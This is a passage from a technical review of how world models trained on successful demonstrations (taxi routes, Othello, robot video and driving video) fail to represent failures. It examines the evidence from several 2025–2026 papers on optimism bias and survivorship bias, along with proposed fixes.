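Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two models that another group had trained to predict the next move, one on championship games and the other on games of randomly generated legal moves. Both sets of games follow the same rules, but champions avoid most of the legal moves.

In the compression test, which here compares two openings that lead to the same position, the championship model scored 0.00 and the synthetic model scored 0.98. Their distinction recall was 0.27 and 1.00, respectively. Both models always produced legal games when no moves were replaced. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 66% of games legally. When they replaced 10%, it completed only 5%. The synthetic model never fell below 96%, even when the researchers replaced half the moves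 with the ones it rated least likely.

Othello has no equivalent of the noisy shortest paths, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of the amount of data. A program can generate unlimited random games, but only a finite number of championship games exist. The result is useful mainly because it comes from a different environment, one without geography or destinations.

### What the random driver leaves out

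Even the random-walk model failed the compression test for half the states and completed only about half its trips in the hardest detour test. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by its routes, adding a street wherever the model made an impossible turn. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into valid routes at the model's error rate, which gave a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that its errors were not just occasional slips.

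Beckmann and colleagues dispute this. They found an accurate map inside the model and traced most of the errors to moments when it lost track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another one can become stronger, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The control with random errors does not rule out this explanation, because these mistakes are not random.

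These failures also depend on the driver. A random walker rarely gets far, so training trips typically end nine moves from where they began. On the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, the shortest route was typically 32 moves. A model that wanders like its demonstrator can therefore be 60 moves into a trip and still at least 20 from the destination. This situation makes up 0.1% of the moments in the training distribution and 5.4% of those on the test trips, but it accounted for 57% of the trips that left the map. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such situations to the training data.

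Strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised success in the hardest detour test from 63% to 72% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the failures, but most remained after this correction.

They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network correctly identified the intersection at the end of both routes. With the routes held fixed, moving the destination further away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. The test seems to penalise errors on the long drive after that intersection, so the random-walk model's score of 0.50 is poor evidence of a bad map. The efficient-route models' internal maps were still poor by the other measures.

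The random-walk model inherited the driver's wandering along with the map. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful routes were 3.7 times the shortest possible length. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the network's activity that controls this wandering. Adjusting it cut the routes to 1.3 times the shortest possible length, while the share of trips that ended at the destination fell from 95% to 89%. In this model, at least, the adjustment changed much of the demonstrator's habit and kept the knowledge of the streets.

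### Predicting several turns ahead

A developer who has only recordings of efficient drivers can't train on random driving instead. Researchers have therefore tried to get a better map from the same routes by changing the training task. In *multi-token prediction*, the model learns to predict several upcoming turns instead of one. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same place, their remaining turns are the same, so predicting several of those turns should push the network to represent the two routes alike.

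Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tested the idea on the shortest-path set. They also found a side effect in a simple model trained to predict two steps ahead. Given the routes A, C, E and B, D, E, the model also strengthened the link from A to D, because D leads to E just as C does. Neither route contains that link. Their method reduces such false shortcuts by training each long-range prediction to match the network's internal state further along the real route.

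| Training method | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One turn ahead | 0.11 | 0.21 | 69.2% |
| Eight turns ahead | 0.11 | 0.18 | 71.6% |
| Eight turns ahead, matched to later internal states | 0.14 | 0.20 | 73.3% |

The best method reduced failures from 30.8% to 26.7% of routes. Zhong and colleagues did not report results for more frequent detours, where the original shortest-path model failed almost completely. Looking further ahead provides limited help with these data, because the additional turns all come from the same efficient driver and never include a recovery from a wrong turn.

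The gains were larger with the random-walk data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained 88-million-parameter models on this set for six passes instead of one. When random detours replaced 75% of turns, the model that predicted one turn ahead produced valid routes 85% of the time. Multi-token prediction raised this to 95%, as did their own method, which trains the network to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next turn. These scores can't be compared with the 74% that Vafa and colleagues reported, because Teoh and colleagues tested only destinations up to 50 moves away, half the original limit. Beckmann and colleagues ran the adversarial version of the test without that restriction and found that predicting the internal state made almost no difference. Models completed 78.5% of trips with it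 and 77.5% without it.

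## Robot video models trained on successful demonstrations

The taxi models failed after a single forced turn because their data came from efficient drivers and had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Robot recordings similarly contain few dropped or missed objects. A video model trained on them can learn that a cup near a plate ends up on the plate, whatever the robot's hand does.

### Practising inside a video model

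An action-conditioned video model generates the video a robot's camera would record if the robot made a given series of movements. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai et al., 2026) builds one from Cosmos-Predict 2, a general video generator. Each training example contains a few recorded frames, the positions of the robot's hand over the next steps, and the frames that followed. The model receives a noisy version of the later frames and learns to remove the noise, guided by the earlier frames and the hand positions. To make a prediction, it applies the same process to pure noise.

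The trained model can stand in for the robot and its surroundings. A policy receives one real image and chooses 24 actions, the model generates the resulting frames, and the policy responds to those frames with more actions. Developers can estimate the policy's real success rate from the share of generated attempts that succeed. They can also train the policy on these attempts by making the actions in the successful ones more likely. Liu and colleagues did this with a real robot arm, and its success rate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% at placing a cup on a plate and from 26.7% to 40.0% at pushing a cube into a dustpan.

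Both uses require the model to predict failures correctly. If it predicts a successful lift after a missed grasp, a bad policy gets a good score, and further training reinforces the missed grasp.

Developers collect most robot datasets as examples for robots to imitate, so the datasets contain few failures. Failures on real hardware are also slow and sometimes risky to collect. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out near-successes, attempts that fail because the hand is slightly out of position. With near-successes in the training data, the generated video ended in the correct outcome for 92% and 90% of test recordings on two simulated tasks and 90% on the real robot. Without them, the figures were 60%, 66% and 54%.

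### Six ways to spoil a demonstration

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) created *MiraBench*, a benchmark published in May 2026, to measure this problem across many models. They define *optimism bias* as the probability that a model's video shows success when the actions it received would really fail:

OB = P( generated video shows success | the actions fail in reality )

A model that always shows the failure has a bias of 0, and one that always shows success has a bias of 1. The benchmark reports 1 − OB, which it calls failure preservation.

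To get failing actions, the researchers kept the first image of each successful recording and altered the later commands in six ways.

| Spoiled action | Change to the commands | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak grip | Halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Premature release | Cut the hand commands to 2% of their size between 40% and 80% | The object falls on the way |
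| Carry slip | Run the hand's movements early by a quarter of the recording | The hand opens before the arm arrives |
| Contact oscillation | Shake both arms between 25% and 70% | The hand gets no stable grasp |
| Wrist tilt | Turn the wrists by about 46 degrees between 15% and 85% | The hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
| Approach overshoot | Enlarge the left arm's joint commands by 30% between 10% and 75% | The hand misses the object |

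Yang and colleagues explain optimism bias by splitting a model's prediction into two factors. With v for the video, o for the first image and a for the actions,

p(v|o,a) ∝ p_prior(v|o) × p_residual(v|o,a)

The first factor is the odds of success given the scene alone, and the second is how much the commanded actions change those odds. Suppose the scene makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and releasing the cup early shifts the odds towards failure by a factor of five. The odds of success are then 19 to 5, so the model still gives success a probability of 79%, even though a cup released in mid-air has almost no chance of reaching the plate.

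Bayes' rule can put any prediction in this form, so the formula fits accurate models as well as biased ones. On this account, the bias arises because the second factor is too weak in models trained on successes. The first factor is an action-free prediction, which averages over what the demonstrators did, and they nearly always succeeded. If they had often dropped the cup, this factor would favor success less strongly for the same scene. MiraBench tests only the finished videos, so it supports this account only indirectly.

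### Larger models and better pictures

The benchmark covers 12 model configurations. Six receive the robot's commands as numbers. The other six receive a written instruction that describes the failure, for example that the robot "releases its grip prematurely". The test is easier for the models that receive text, because the others must infer the failure from joint positions.

Trained annotators judged 906 generated videos. To assess optimism, they answered 18 questions comparing the real recording, the prediction for the original actions and the prediction for the spoiled ones. The main text gives 16,704 judgements, but an appendix gives 11,495, which matches the appendix's counts of videos and questions. Yang and colleagues used the annotations to check an automatic judge, a vision-language model that compares the two predictions in seven frames near the end. The prediction for the spoiled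 actions counts as optimistic if the model classifies the object as being in the same state in most of those frames. Its results matched the annotators' on 87.8% of the clear cases.

In the table, "GR1" marks models with extra training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Parameters | Tasks completed with the original actions | Failures preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
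| DreamDojo | Commands | 2 billion | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo | Commands | 14 billion | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | Commands | 2 billion | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | Commands | 14 billion | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | Commands | 2 billion | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | Commands | 14 billion | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | Text | 14 billion | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 14 billion | 58% | 87.2% |
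| Wan 2.2 | Text | 5 billion | 92% | 56.4% |
| Happy Horse | Text | Undisclosed | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Text | Undisclosed | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | Undisclosed | 100% | 35.9% |

In all three pairs of models that differ only in size, the larger model preserved fewer failures. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, so each model was probably tested on about 39 spoiled actions, which would make the difference for Cosmos-GR1 only about one video. Extra training on GR-1 recordings raised the small DreamDojo's task completion from 14% to 92% but reduced its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that more training on successes improves normal performance without teaching a model what failure looks like.

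The judge's method weakens some of these comparisons. It checks whether the spoiled prediction differs from the original one, not whether it shows a failure. The small DreamDojo without extra training completed few tasks even with the original actions, so its two predictions could differ because both were poor, and its 48.7% may overstate how well it responded to the spoiled actions. The judge also identified only a third of the Happy Horse predictions that annotators considered optimistic, so that model's 56.4% is probably too high.

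Convincing video did not ensure that a model preserved failures either. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every task with the original actions and scored 100 for keeping objects the same when they were briefly hidden, but it preserved only 35.9% of failures.

Yang and colleagues had also argued from a pilot study that visual quality and optimism are separate, but the pilot's figures conflict.

| Model | Optimism bias, main table | Optimism bias, appendix | Visual quality, main table | Visual quality, appendix |
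| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy Horse | 35.7% | 62.1% | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| Wan 2.1 | 50.0% | 3.4% | 0.48 | 3.52 |
| DreamDojo, 2 billion | 23.3% | 83.3% | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 15.0% | not given | 2.83 | not given |

The discussion in the main text gives 62.1% for Happy Horse and describes Wan 2.1's bias as low, which agrees with the appendix rather than the main table. The appendix also fits the full benchmark better, where Wan 2.1 was optimistic in only 12.8% of tests. Each visual quality score in the appendix is exactly 4 minus the score in the main table, so one of the scales is reversed. Wan 2.1 made the worst videos if the main table is right, and they may have been too poor to show a recognisable success. If the appendix is right, it made the best videos of the three models listed there and was also the least biased. The pilot therefore can't show how visual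 quality relates to optimism.

Yang and colleagues assumed that their spoiled actions would fail but did not carry them out, so some of the predicted successes counted as optimism across the whole benchmark may have been correct. When other researchers tried the same six kinds of change on a different robot in a simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. At 40% of full severity, 48 of 336 attempts failed, and at 60%, 123 of 336 did. MiraBench used a severity of 50%, although the two scales may not match.

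### Carrying out the spoiled actions

Those attempts come from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who propose a correction called CureWM in *World Models Dream of Success*, published in October 2026. It has three steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration, choose a moment such as the grasp, and spoil the actions from then on at several levels of severity.
2. Carry out each altered sequence from the same starting position, in a simulator or on a real robot, and record whether it succeeds.
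3. Fine-tune an existing model on the new failures and the new successes, together with its original data.

The second step supplies information about the effects of untried actions, which cannot be determined from recordings alone. The model's design and training objective stay the same.

The main experiment used the world-action model Cosmos Policy, which also outputs a value, a number that should be high when success is likely. Its official training data already included 300 failures among 2,000 recordings. Xu and colleagues suggest that the data lacked examples of different actions taken from the same situation, so a model could fit the outcomes without using the action.

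A pair of recordings with the same start, one a success and one a failure, changes this. A model that ignores the action can do no better than give each recording a 50% chance of success. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this gives a total of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per pair, while a model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. This argument explains why such pairs should help, but it doesn't establish that the released model ignored its action input.

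To train CureWM, Xu and colleagues added 242 failures and 580 successes from LIBERO-Goal, one of four task sets in the simulated benchmark LIBERO. They compared CureWM with a baseline given the same amount of extra training on the official data alone. Optimism here is the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5, and a false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less. AUC measures how well the values rank successes above failures, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the baseline first and CureWM second.

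| Tasks | Optimism | AUC | False alarms | Robot's task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.55% → 30.17% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.03% → 47.68% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% | 95.6% → 96.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.85% → 37.41% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% → 2.51% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

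On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline could not distinguish successes from failures, while CureWM did so fairly well. Part of the improvement carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, even though CureWM had no spoiled demonstrations from either. The 30.17% figure is from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9% and ranged as high as 43.0%.

The improvement also depended on the type of failure. The AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip and from 0.57 to 0.78 for premature release, but stayed near 0.5 for contact oscillation. For wrist tilt it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35.0% to 68.4%. The model seems to have learned partly to associate any wrist tilt with failure, including the many tilts that did no harm.

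### Pessimism and discrimination

The LIBERO-10 result shows that a low optimism score can be misleading. The model predicted success, meaning a value above 0.5, for only 9 of the 359 failures (2.51%, compared with 30.17% on LIBERO-Goal). But it also predicted success for only 2 of the 331 successes (0.6%). A program that always output zero would have no optimism bias and would be equally useless for choosing between actions.

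The low values probably come from discounting, although Xu and colleagues do not test this. During training, the value of a success shrinks by 1% for every step that remains, so any point in an episode more than 68 steps from the end has a target below 0.5, even if the robot goes on to succeed. LIBERO-10 contains long tasks. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the AUC would stay at 0.493, meaning the model would still not rank successes above failures.

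A model can become less optimistic about failing actions by giving every action a lower value, without getting better at discriminating between failure and success. Xu and colleagues measure discrimination with a *value gap*, the average value of successful sequences minus that of failing ones. In one test, they deliberately labelled all the spoiled demonstrations as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Judged only by optimism on the failures used in training, the resulting model looked better than CureWM, since it was optimistic 10.3% of the time compared with 16.9%. But it gave successful actions an average value of just 0.147, and it discriminated less well on new failures, with a value gap of 0.103 against CureWM's 0.282.

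The same distinction matters when deciding which failures to collect. Spoiling demonstrations takes some work, and a robot's own policy produces failures anyway. To compare the two sources, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times and got 238 failures. They selected 140 of these and 140 counterfactual failures from spoiled demonstrations, with equal numbers for each task. They then trained one model on each set for 7,500 steps, adding the same 580 successes to both.

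| Training data | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Value gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With ordinary failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With counterfactual failures | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Ordinary failures mostly made the model more pessimistic. They cut optimism by 12.4 points, but lowered the values of successful actions almost as much as those of failing ones. Counterfactual failures lowered the values of failing actions by 0.131 and those of successful actions by only 0.010.

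However, the test favours the counterfactual failures, because the researchers produced all 484 test failures by the same six kinds of change. The advantage might be smaller for mistakes the policy makes by itself. The two sources also differ in more than their starting situations. For example, every ordinary failure ran until the time limit, so the recording does not show when things went wrong. Xu and colleagues accept that a shared beginning may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

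### A cup on a real arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the correction on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, which predicts video and has no value output, so they compared the last predicted image with recordings of the real failure and the matching success. They counted a prediction as optimistic if that image was closer to the success. After the model was trained on successful demonstrations in the new scene, its predictions were optimistic for 65 of 71 real failures.

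They then trained CureWM on 90 failures and 55 successes, and a baseline on 31 of those successes. In two evaluations with a total of 30 new failures, the baseline's predictions were optimistic for 27 and CureWM's for 10. Predictions for successful actions changed much less. The baseline had fewer training recordings, which might have put it at a disadvantage, but adding CureWM's other 24 successes did not make its predictions less optimistic in the first evaluation.

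Three people also watched generated videos from the first evaluation without knowing which model had made them. They judged that the model without the correction showed success for 8 of the 15 failing actions, and CureWM for none. The image comparison gave 13 and 6, so it counted more false successes than the viewers did. For the five successful actions, the viewers recognised success in all of CureWM's videos and three of the other model's, so the correction did not make CureWM predict failure for every action.

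The correction did not carry over to a new object. Earlier training on cup failures did not make the predictions less optimistic when the arm had to pick up a cube, but training on cube failures did.

### Better predictions and worse actions

Learning from failures can also affect how the robot behaves, because Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict outcomes and choose actions. The effect was small on LIBERO. The released model completed 98.65% of tasks on average, the baseline 96.80% and CureWM 96.55%, so most of the drop in success came from the extra training, not the failures.

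In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the damage was greater. After 5,000 steps of training that included spoiled grasps, the model's values responded about four times as strongly to changes in the actions. But the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. This is partly because a failed recording teaches the network to produce the failing movements as well as to predict their result. When the researchers stopped training the network to reproduce those movements, the robot closed the door in all 30 attempts and opened the drawer in 20. The model's values then responded less to changes in the actions, though still more than the released model's.

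Training for 20,000 steps brought the robot back to 26 drawers and 29 doors. With 30 attempts per task, small differences mean little, but the drop from 28 to 17 is unlikely to be chance. Xu and colleagues also had the robot generate several candidate actions and take the one with the highest predicted value, but found no clear improvement. They have therefore shown that the model predicts failures better, but not that a planner can use those predictions to choose better actions.

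### Predicted and actual success rates

Estimating a policy's success rate demands less of a world model than planning does, and two other models from October 2026 did it well. They get information about failure in different ways.

*ProWorld*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), learns from failures that occurred in a simulator. The researchers replayed successful grasps with the arm slightly displaced and kept the attempts in which the object barely left the table. These failures made up 10% of the data in the final fine-tuning.

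*DreamTrue*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), trains a video model on altered actions without carrying them out. The researchers change where the hand's path ends and have the model generate several videos of the result. A second model scores each video for visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it, and training makes the video model more likely to generate videos that score well. The scoring model learned from people's judgements of about 44,900 videos. In 160 tests with altered actions, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48.12% to 6.25%.

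A predicted video can look plausible and still be wrong. It may show a cup slipping out of a grip that would have held it, yet contain no visible defect. Training of this kind could in principle make a model too pessimistic, so comparing its predictions with actual outcomes is a useful check.

Li and colleagues made that comparison with 240 recorded action sequences from four policies on three simulated two-handed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.08 percentage points on average, against 12.92 for a comparison model. Each rate comes from about ten attempts, so the average error is less than one attempt. DreamTrue overestimated success by only 0.42 points overall, which suggests it had not become pessimistic.

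Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing predictions with real-robot results for three policies on four tasks. The policy reacts to the generated images and the robot's predicted joint positions, so an early error can change everything that follows. DreamTrue's test used actions fixed in advance. Both teams fitted a straight line to predicted against actual success rates, and the lines give the following predictions for a weak and a strong policy.

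| Model | Prediction if the policy really succeeds 10% of the time | Prediction if it really succeeds 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamTrue's comparison model | 17.9% | 82.2% |
| DreamTrue | 9.4% | 81.7% |
| ProWorld without failure data | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| ProWorld with failure data | 18.7% | 76.1% |

Optimistic models mainly overestimate the success rates of weak policies, because these policies produce most of the failures that a model can wrongly predict as successes. Failure data removed part of this error from ProWorld, but for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the model still predicted almost twice that rate. DreamTrue's estimates are closer to the actual success rates, but the two tests differ too much to show which model is better.

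When Wang and colleagues added failure data, the correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because a correlation is unaffected if every prediction is too high by the same amount. ProWorld could already rank policies well without failure data. Correcting the overestimates would be more useful to someone who needs to know whether a policy is good enough to use.

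A model that gives accurate estimates for existing policies can still predict poorly for a policy that trains inside it, because training changes the policy's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues trained their arm to push a cube in generated video, the policy began to move its hand in front of the cube, and the model predicted the result of that movement badly. They recorded the new policy on the real robot, added its successes and failures to the video model's data, and trained the policy again. Its success rate on the real robot rose from 40.0% to 53.3% with the cube, and from 36.7% to 50.0% with the cup.

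## Driving models that turn collisions into safe endings

A robotics team can let an arm drop cups to give its video model failures to learn from, but a driving team can't crash cars on public roads. Nearly all recorded driving ends safely, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this a *survivorship bias*. Datasets such as nuScenes, a standard collection of city drives, contain dangerous moments, but somebody almost always prevented the crash. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended well.

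Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterScene* that road users other than the driver of the recording car also keep traffic safe, for example when a car yields at a junction or a pedestrian waits before stepping out. A driving model can therefore inherit the habits of everyone the car records.

Suppose a car pulls out in front of the recording car 1,000 times. The driver brakes 990 times. The other ten times, the driver sees that the other car is already stopping and drives on. No recording ends in a crash, and the other car stopped every time the driver didn't brake. The other car's movement is a confounder, and a model whose input omits it will predict that driving on is safe.

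### Half a second before impact

To measure the bias, the researchers selected 100 videos of collisions involving the camera car from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam footage. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one image and the camera car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move, and then generated 25 frames. People watched the results in random order, with the model names hidden, and recorded whether each video showed a collision.

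The researchers compared two published driving models, Vista and GEM, with one of their own. They built theirs by fine-tuning a general video generator on 7,700 nuScenes clips and 7,939 MM-AU clips, 6,194 of which show crashes. Part of the training gave extra weight to image areas containing other road users.

When the video started half a second before impact, Vista showed the collision in 9% of scenes, GEM in 12% and the accident-trained model in 86%. Vista and GEM did even worse at the earlier starting times. A missed collision is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model at two seconds before impact, because someone could still have swerved successfully and the test includes only scenes in which nobody did. At half a second, little uncertainty about the outcome remains.

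### How the collisions disappeared

The people who labelled the videos also sorted the missed collisions at half a second into four groups.

| What the video shows | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The camera car leaves the path it was given | GEM stops the car before it reaches a crossing van |
| Another road user changes speed or direction | GEM makes the car in front accelerate away |
| Another road user vanishes | Vista removes the crossing van |
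| The gap stops closing, or the video freezes or degrades | Vista makes the car in front keep pace with the camera car |

Both models failed most often by making the camera car leave its path. This failure and the last group together made up nearly two thirds of all scenes. In roughly another quarter, road users changed course or vanished.

When the camera car leaves its path, the model seems to replace the specified action with what careful drivers did. If drivers in the training data nearly always brake for a crossing van, a model can predict the braking from the image and make little use of the path. Models trained on Push-T similarly responded less to the action where the expert was predictable.

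This failure can badly mislead a planner. The researchers' own planning method scores a candidate path's safety from the generated video, but its progress and comfort from the path itself. If the path has the car drive on but the video shows it braking, the path gets credit for both the safety of braking and the progress of driving on.

When the other car yields in a video, the model has made a different kind of mistake. It has followed the specified action but filled in other people's usual behaviour. Relying on that behaviour is risky for a planner, as it was for the sequence models whose plans depended on the car in front speeding away. The prediction may still be reasonable on average, since a single image doesn't show how fast a van is moving. The videos in which a van vanishes probably have more to do with the video generator failing to keep objects in the scene, since no driver's habit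 could explain them. The last group includes both videos of cars moving at the same speed, which is an ordinary traffic pattern, and videos that failed.

Even the departures from the path have several possible explanations, and we can't distinguish them with these data. Vista and GEM may follow paths loosely even in safe scenes. The paths could also be inaccurate, because the researchers had to estimate them from the dashcam footage. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same path in a similar scene without an obstacle. If the car followed the path there but braked when a van was in the way, the careful drivers in the training data would be the more likely cause.

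The timing of the path input causes another difficulty. The accident-trained model receives the path as four points, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, which at about six frames per second is roughly 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after the start. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four points lie after the collision. If the real car stopped abruptly on impact, the path may reveal the crash, and a model trained on accidents could have learned to recognise such paths. The same timing might explain some of the videos in which Vista or GEM stops the car early, since a path that ends just beyond the point of impact looks much like one that ends just before it.

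The accident-trained model differs from the other two in more than its crash footage. It also trained on ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection, with the extra weight on road users. The researchers trained a version without that weighting, but used it to test how well generated road users follow prescribed movements, not how often collisions appear. Training the same model without the 6,194 crash clips would show how much of the gap between 12% and 86% comes from the crashes.

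### False alarms and choices between plans

The researchers also tested routine driving, because a model that showed a crash in every video would have perfect recall. On 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, the accident-trained model showed a collision in 8%, compared with 2% each for Vista and GEM. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. The look of dashcam footage alone therefore does not explain the accident-trained model's collisions, though near misses would be a harder test than ordinary driving.

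Crashes made up 41% of the model's training examples, after the researchers repeated clips of turns to balance the data. Crashes are far rarer on the road. If one situation in 1,000 were about to end in a collision, a model with 86% recall and a false collision rate of 1% would predict about twelve false collisions for every correct one. A sample of 100 clips is too small to distinguish a false collision rate of 1% from a much lower one.

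The researchers next tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They took 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM in which two driving programs proposed different plans and only one plan succeeded. Each program had the successful plan in half of the scenes. A world model generated a video for each plan, and the plan with the higher score was chosen.

| How the plan was chosen | Average NAVSIM score |
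| --- | --- |
| With Vista's videos | 0.637 |
| With the accident-trained model's videos | 0.783 |
| By an oracle that always picks the better plan | 0.959 |

The failing plan in each pair scored below 0.2, so these averages correspond to a correct choice in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes with Vista and 77% to 82% with the accident-trained model, compared with 50% by chance. None of these plans came from a recorded crash, so paths that reveal an impact can't explain the result.

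The researchers also drove a van at 2 to 4 metres per second while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. They ran six trials and chose ten images from each, five taken before the dummy began to cross and five taken while the van was responding. For each image, the model chose between driving on and braking, and the researchers counted the safety driver's action as correct. The table adds two fixed rules for comparison.

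| Method | Correct before the crossing (30 images) | Correct during the response (30 images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Accident-trained model | 90% | 100% |
| Always drive on | 100% | 0% |
| Always brake | 0% | 100% |

In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at a constant distance although the van was supposed to be approaching it. For another image from a crossing, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59 with Vista's predictions. With the accident-trained model's predictions, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98.

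Images from the same trial are similar, so the evidence is closer to six cases than to 60. The scoring also measures agreement with a careful driver, not whether the van would avoid a collision. All three of the accident-trained model's errors came in the last image before the dummy moved, when braking a little early might have been sensible. The model never controlled the van and is currently too slow to do so, since it takes about 23 seconds to generate one video.

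### What would have happened in this drive

People can also ask counterfactual questions about a dashcam recording, such as whether there would have been a crash if the driver had accelerated. Developers often present video models as able to answer such questions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving the model a new action is not enough to answer them.

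Suppose a red car emerges from a side street as a driver approaches a junction. To find out what would have happened if the driver had accelerated, a user normally gives the model the faster path and the frames from before the red car appeared, which don't show that it is coming. If a car emerges on one in 20 such approaches, a well-calibrated model will include one in 5% of its videos. That is a good forecast for approaches of this kind, but the other 95% of the videos omit a car that was there on this approach.

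Let H be the shared history, F the recording of what followed, a′ the new action, Y the resulting video and w the state of the world, including whatever is still out of sight. The usual prediction averages over every world that fits the history:

p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

The question about this drive allows only worlds that also fit what happened next:

p(Y_a′ | H, F) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F) dw

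In causal theory, computing the second quantity takes three steps. The first, *abduction*, uses the whole recording to infer what the world contained. The next replaces the action, and the last predicts the result. Video models usually skip abduction. This problem is separate from survivorship bias because it would matter even if the training data contained plenty of crashes. In this example, the danger has not yet appeared in the image, whereas in the accident test it is usually visible half a second before impact.

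Nobody can film the same moment on a real road twice with different actions, so Zhang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA. They created 186 cases in which a car emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. They ran each case once as the recorded drive, once with the camera car moving differently, and once with the new movement but without the event. All three runs share 1.5 seconds of history and then continue for one second. The *recovered fraction* uses a neural network's image features to compare a prediction with the last two runs. It is 1 if the prediction matches the true outcome (the run with the event), 0 if it matches the run without it, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

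Their remedy estimates the distance of every pixel in the later part of the recording and turns the pixels into coloured points in space. It then redraws those points from where the camera would have been under the new action. The video model, without further training, fills in whatever the recording didn't show.

| Model | Cases | New action only | With evidence from the recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
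| Vista | Side street | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Vista | All | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | Side street | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DrivingWorld | All | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Nearly all of this gain comes from moving the pixels. Pasting the redrawn points into the ordinary prediction, without further processing by the video model, already gave overall fractions of 0.68 and 0.67. The later steps mainly made the pictures cleaner.

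Zhang and colleagues also tested Vista with the wrong frames as evidence. Frames from half a second earlier gave a recovered fraction of only 0.40, compared with 0.66 for the correct frames in the same test. Frames from a different drive with a similar event still gave 0.62, because they also contained a car in roughly the right place. But the resulting images were much less like the real ones, with a perceptual distance of 0.564 instead of 0.225. A high recovered fraction is therefore not enough to show that a prediction belongs to the right drive.

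The method assumes that other road users would have moved exactly as they did in the recording. This is reasonable for about a second, roughly the time a driver needs to react, but not for longer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed, but keeps walking in the reconstructed video. The method also needs a recording of what happened next, so it can help an accident investigator but not a planner that has to decide now.

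### Failures staged in a simulator

Planners need examples of failures before they happen, and a simulator can produce them safely. Jing and colleagues create dangerous traffic by changing the behaviour of one other road user. Their program picks the road user whose caution seems to prevent a collision, steers it towards the point of conflict and removes its delay, while everyone else reacts. In long simulations, this produced a collision rate of 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method, and the movements stayed closer to recorded traffic. The reactions still come from a model of recorded traffic, so the other drivers may be too good at getting out of the way.

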